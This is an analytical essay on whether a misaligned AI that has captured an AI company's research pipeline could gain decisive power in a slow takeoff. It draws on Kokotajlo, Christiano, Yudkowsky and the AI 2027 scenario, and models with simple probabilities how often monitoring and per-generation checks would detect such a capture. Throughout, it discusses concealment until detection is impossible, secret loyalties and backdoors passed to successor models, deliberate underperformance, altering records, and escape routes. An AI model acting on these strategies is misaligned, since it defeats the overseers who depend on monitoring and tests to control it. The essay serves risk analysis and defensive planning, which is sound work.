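Defenders would find it harder to choose an AI they could trust inside a captured pipeline. OpenAI says it is spending significantly more computing power on monitoring its models' reasoning so that it can intervene sooner. But Pistillo and colleagues warn that AI monitors may share blind spots with the agents they watch. A captor might also have helped to train the newest monitors, so a model from before the capture would be safer to rely on. If AI progress ran at ten times the ordinary pace, a trusted model that was three months old would be two and a half years of ordinary progress behind the agents it was checking. People would also need time to test any newer model before they trusted it.

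## Can a captured pipeline be decisive without a fast takeoff?

In a slow takeoff, people have longer to discover a capture, but the captor also has longer to spread its influence. Nobody can rule out a slow takeoff. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, gives a median of two years between AI that can fully automate coding and superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at every cognitive task. He sees roughly a one-in-five chance that it takes ten years or more.

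### Can one project stay ahead for years?

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, starts from Christiano's view that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He argues that even then there is at least a 30% chance that one project or AI will be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage if it chooses to.

Kokotajlo argues from historical examples. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, after iron-hulled steamships arrived, and he thinks Germany in 1939 could probably have beaten the entire world of 1910. If a 30-year lead was enough then, three years should be enough when progress is 10 times as fast, and about four months when it is 100 times as fast. Kokotajlo says he is no historian, and the analogy is loose because sinking an old fleet is much easier than occupying the countries that sent it.

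The project would also have to keep its lead. Kokotajlo expects leaks and spying to increase much less than the pace of research, because people, companies and governments would work much as they do now. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. The project also wouldn't have to sell its discoveries to survive, because investors or a parent company could fund it. Google's parent company did this for DeepMind while DeepMind was losing about a billion dollars a year.

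Kokotajlo later withdrew part of this argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If everyone innovates 10 times as fast, a project needs 10 times as many secret ideas to stay a year ahead. A project that makes most of its progress from public discoveries can't build up secrets that quickly, so its lead in time shrinks even as its lead in ideas grows. He concluded that keeping a three-year lead through a slow takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years in the twentieth century.

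One reader asked whether the lead in ideas might be what matters for taking over the world, and Kokotajlo replied that it might. As a toy example, suppose the ordinary pace is 100 new ideas a year, so a 30-year lead is 3,000 ideas. The leader starts 100 ideas ahead and keeps its discoveries secret, while its rivals publish all of theirs.

| Pace of progress | Time to a 3,000-idea lead if the leader finds 10% of its new ideas itself | The same, if it finds 30% |
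|---|---|---|
| 10 times the ordinary pace | 29 years | 10 years |
| 100 times the ordinary pace | 2.9 years | 1 year |

In this model, tripling the leader's share helps exactly as much as tripling the speed. So a captor can make up for a slower takeoff by controlling more of the world's research, but it would need much more. Kokotajlo suggests in his review that a corporation with 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough. He may be right if secret ideas help the captor find more ideas, an effect the table ignores. Without that feedback, a captor at the slower pace would have to stay hidden for about a decade.

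### Rivals with nearly the same AI

Christiano expects the captor's rivals to have strong AI too. As quoted in *Comments on "Takeoff Speeds"* (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), he argues that an AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would give its owner almost as much military capability. He also argues that if somebody can raise the money to train an AI that could take over the world, it was almost certainly worthwhile for somebody else to spend half as much six months earlier on an AI that could already make enormous profits. By the time the captor had its best model, many others would have been using comparable ones.

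Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects a very fast takeoff, replies that an earlier system can have nearly all of a later system's technology and almost none of its effect. Chimpanzees share most of humans' biology but have made no progress toward reaching the Moon. A nuclear reactor just below the critical point behaves completely differently from one just above it. These examples show that small technical improvements can have sudden effects, but not that improvements in AI research will. Much of the debate is about which historical cases AI research resembles.

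Yudkowsky's point about concealment matters more for a captured pipeline. He argues that an AI that can hide only 95% of what its actions mean will do nothing suspicious, to avoid being caught, but will act once it is certain it can hide everything. If so, AI could become gradually more dangerous without giving gradual warnings. Yudkowsky adds that developers may see an AI's early attempts to avoid forbidden actions as good behaviour.

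The incidents of 2026 count against the strongest version of this, since OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems though they were far from able to hide it. But an AI with long-term plans would have more to lose than those agents did, so people might be wrong to expect every misaligned model to be as careless.

In a comment that the review quotes, Christiano agrees with Kokotajlo that a major world power could pull ahead and win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated. He doubts that a company could do the same. Kokotajlo replies that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagines a corporation, probably one already taken over by its own AI, gaining control of the US government through lobbying, activism and some underhand methods, without ever having to fight it.

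In a slow takeoff, the more serious threat is that a government will take advice from a company whose AI research pipeline has been captured. Rivals with good AI can defend their networks and match the captor's weapons, but they can't easily stop a government from taking that advice.

### From one model to the next

A captor that steers the main project could also keep its influence without a technical lead. It could do this through the misalignment cycle that Pistillo and colleagues describe, in which each model passes its misalignment on to the next. The AI could tamper with training data and reward signals, hold back research on reducing misalignment, or plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only under certain conditions.

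Pistillo and colleagues argue that these risks could begin to appear now, even without an intelligence explosion or AI systems that design their successors by themselves, although an explosion would make the risks much worse. This is plausible, because a company trains new models whether research is fast or slow. But they describe people losing control of an AI system, which requires much less than an AI gaining control of the world. A captor could influence five generations of models and still be confined to a company that had fallen behind its competitors.

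The successor doesn't have to share all the captor's goals either. In AI 2027, the misaligned model Agent-4 is unsure of its own goals, so it makes its successor want a world that is safe for Agent-4. Such a hidden commitment to one party's interests is called a secret loyalty. The party could also be a person, such as an executive or a foreign spy who interfered with training. A model with a secret loyalty could do honest and useful work for years, and would need to betray its users only when a decision affected the party it served.

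Existing tests may not be good enough to find such a model. According to Pistillo and colleagues, standard alignment evaluations recently failed to distinguish production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned, including one called Hacker-Opus. Models are also getting better at recognising when they are being tested. A longer takeoff might help researchers develop better tests, but if they kept using the same ones, several more generations of models could pass them.

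### Growing dependence

A slow takeoff also gives institutions time to build their work around one company's models, which helps a captor that stays inside that company. In the AXRP interview, Lifland explains that Agent-4 stays because an escaped AI would have few chips, and people would turn against it if they noticed it. By staying, an AI keeps its chips and may also get a growing say in the company's decisions, then in the government's, because managers and officials see that colleagues who use it get more done.

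Lifland suspects that governments will mostly trust one company's AI, even if several companies have about equally good models. The favoured company could then crush its competitors. If he is right, whoever captured that company's pipeline could gain a lot of power with little or no technical advantage. But he is unsure. If a government bought from three companies, capturing any one of them would give much less influence.

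Dependence can grow slowly and still be hard to reverse. Kokotajlo's review lists several reasons why a lead might lengthen. The leading project attracts talent and investment, its users give it more data, and it can lobby for regulations that keep competitors out. A captor could benefit from all of these by helping the company succeed. It wouldn't need to do anything that looked like an attack until many people relied on it.

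AI 2027 describes a fast takeoff followed by a slow takeover. AI reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027, but the misaligned AIs don't kill anyone until 2030. In between, they build robots, factories and power plants so that they can survive without people. Lifland says they aren't in a rush, because by then humans are extremely unlikely to take back control. They can wait only because they are already so far ahead. A captor in a slow takeoff would need just as long, and people could still stop it during that time.

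### Checks that come with the calendar

How much the extra time hurts the captor depends on what triggers the checks. Suppose that people have a 10% chance of discovering the capture each month, independently of the other months. The capture then survives *T* months with probability 0.9 to the power of *T*, which is 8% if the captor needs 24 months and 53% if it needs only six.

Now suppose that people check each new model instead, with a 20% chance of discovering the capture every time. If the captor needs five generations, it survives with a probability of 0.8⁵, or 33%. It makes no difference whether the five generations take six months or ten years. With both sorts of check, the probabilities multiply:

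$$P(\text{undiscovered}) = (1-p)^{T}(1-q)^{n}$$

Here *p* is the chance of discovery per month, *q* is the chance per generation, and *n* is the number of generations. The values in the table are illustrative and use *n* = 5.

| Chance of discovery | Capture needs 24 months | Capture needs 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10% a month | 8% survive | 53% survive |
| 20% per generation | 33% | 33% |
| 10% a month and 20% per generation | 3% | 17% |
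| 1% a month and 20% per generation | 26% | 31% |

So speed protects a captor to the extent that checks depend on elapsed time rather than on the number of generations. If the time-based checks have a 10% chance of ending the capture each month, the faster capture is nearly seven times as likely to survive, with or without the checks on each generation. If the monthly chance is 1%, it is only about 1.2 times as likely.

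The assumption that the checks are independent matters a lot, because a captor that gets past a test once may have found a weakness that will still be there next time. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the monthly checks can't detect this kind of capture at all, and otherwise they have a 20% chance each month. The overall chance of detection in the first month is still 10%, but the 24-month capture now has a 50% chance of going undetected instead of 8%, and the six-month capture has a 63% chance. More time helps little if people keep looking in the wrong place. The trouble with Hacker-Opus suggests that this is a realistic worry for alignment tests.

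### Which checks are of which kind?

The amount of human review depends mostly on how much time passes, not on how much research gets done. Anthropic's reviewers read about 50 transcripts a week, and they would probably not read ten times as many if research became ten times as fast. The law sets a quarterly schedule for risk reports. Leaks, resignations and spying also depend on how fast people act. Kokotajlo predicts that leaks won't become 10 to 100 times as frequent in a takeoff, which implies that a fast project would face fewer leaks for the same amount of research, and so would be hindered less by them.

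People still approve the expensive training runs and decide whether to deploy the resulting models. These checks, along with tests before deployment, are repeated for each generation. A faster takeoff doesn't reduce their number as long as the company refuses to continue without them.

A rush could easily reduce the quality of the tests. Pistillo and colleagues warn that the volume and speed of agents' work may force reviewers either to approve it without proper scrutiny or to hand the review to more agents. If a rush cut the chance of discovery from 20% to 5% per generation, the captor's chance of going undetected for five generations would rise from 33% to 77%. A company could avoid this by letting the tests take as long as they need, but that would slow the takeoff.

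Companies can also keep training new models on a regular schedule during a slow takeoff. Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026. At that rate, a 24-month capture would face checks on about 18 models instead of five. If each check had a 20% chance of discovering the capture, it would have only about a 2% chance of going undetected. Such a takeoff is therefore harder for the captor than a slow takeoff in which each generation takes longer.

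Automated monitoring grows with the amount of work. If a captor needs a certain amount of agent activity to reach its goal, monitors that scan every transcript get about the same number of chances to catch it at any speed. But other AI agents filter out most of the flags, and the few that remain go to people, who can only review them at human speed. The best way to make speed less useful to a captor would be to have serious flags stop the work automatically, before anyone reads them.

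### When the captor doesn't want speed

A fast takeoff can also leave the captor with little power, because each new model might have its own goals. A captor that built a far more capable successor could lose power to it as completely as people could. A misaligned AI may therefore want to slow down its own company's research.

Lifland recalls in the AXRP interview that Agent-4, in AI 2027, deliberately underperforms at improving capabilities to gain time to align its successor to itself. It can't delay much, since the company would notice. The rivalry that makes companies hurry would also make it hard for a captor to be cautious.

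The interviewer, Daniel Filan, asks why Agent-4 should succeed at aligning superintelligence on what is basically its first attempt, when people find it so hard. Lifland agrees that the difficulty for people and for AI is probably correlated. His main answer is that far more thought goes into the problem, because Agent-4 is much more capable than human researchers and has many copies. He guesses the increase is at least 1,000 times, adjusted for quality.

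He also suggests that the AI's task could be easier. People are trying to give a model goals it wouldn't otherwise have, whereas the AI may only need to reproduce the goals existing methods already gave it. If the company trained the next model in much the same way, that model might end up with similar goals without any interference.

This is the strongest reply for the captor, but similar training doesn't have to produce a loyal successor. If it makes every model want power for itself, Agent-5 would want power for Agent-5, as Filan points out, and Agent-4 would be in its way. Companies also often train each large model from scratch rather than extending the previous one. An AI that could grow gradually might check at each step that its goals hadn't changed, but one that trained a new network would have to trust that the network shared its goals.

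The captor could also avoid building successors for as long as possible. It could reduce the compute it needs to run and use the freed compute to run more copies, or give those copies better tools. Its goals would stay the same because the model itself wouldn't change. This approach would help most with problems that many copies can work on at once, but it would give up much of the intelligence that new models would bring. The company would probably want those new models anyway.

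The captor might also fail to align a successor, which adds to the risk from people's checks. If it had a 90% chance of aligning each successor, it would have a 59% chance of aligning five in a row. If it also faced the 20% chance of discovery per generation, its overall chance of success would fall to 19%, at any takeoff speed. It could try to reach its goal in fewer generations, but each would then need a much larger jump in ability, which would probably be harder to control. If its chance of aligning each successor also depended on how long it could spend on the work, a faster takeoff would lower its overall chance.

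### When people or another AI intervene

The company may also stop the captor partway. In the good ending of AI 2027, signs of misalignment lead a committee of company and government officials to slow the project for a few months and change how it builds AI. The new methods happen to work, but Lifland says that even the people in the story can't be confident that they do, because they have so little time to test them. The team also tried to write a version in which people succeeded even though a few months weren't enough, but couldn't make it seem realistic. So stopping a fast takeoff might take away the captor's power without giving people a safe way to continue.

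Another AI could expose the captor much more quickly than people could. In the AI Futures Project scenario, the US government orders Agent-4 and its competitor Elara-3 to test each other. In one week, they run hundreds of tests that would have taken human researchers months to devise. A faster takeoff also speeds up this kind of check, as long as the other AI is nearly as capable as the captor and really is on people's side.

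Even after the exposure, the human scientists in the story find the results ambiguous, because Agent-4 has already altered its records and attacks Elara-3's behaviour in turn. The president orders Agent-4 to shut down because it is more likely than not to be misaligned. Chinese experts ask their own AI to interpret the same results, but that AI is secretly working with Agent-4. A second captured pipeline can therefore protect the first by affecting how people read the evidence, even without a better model than anyone else has.

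An AI that had captured the pipeline but expected to lose control of its successor might try to escape. Lifland thinks this may be the strongest reason for an AI to leave the company, since if it stayed it would lose to the next model anyway. But after escaping it would have few chips, and other companies could use their own AI to hunt for it. To have much of a chance, it would need a country willing to host it, or a dangerous ability that didn't require much computing power, such as designing a biological weapon.
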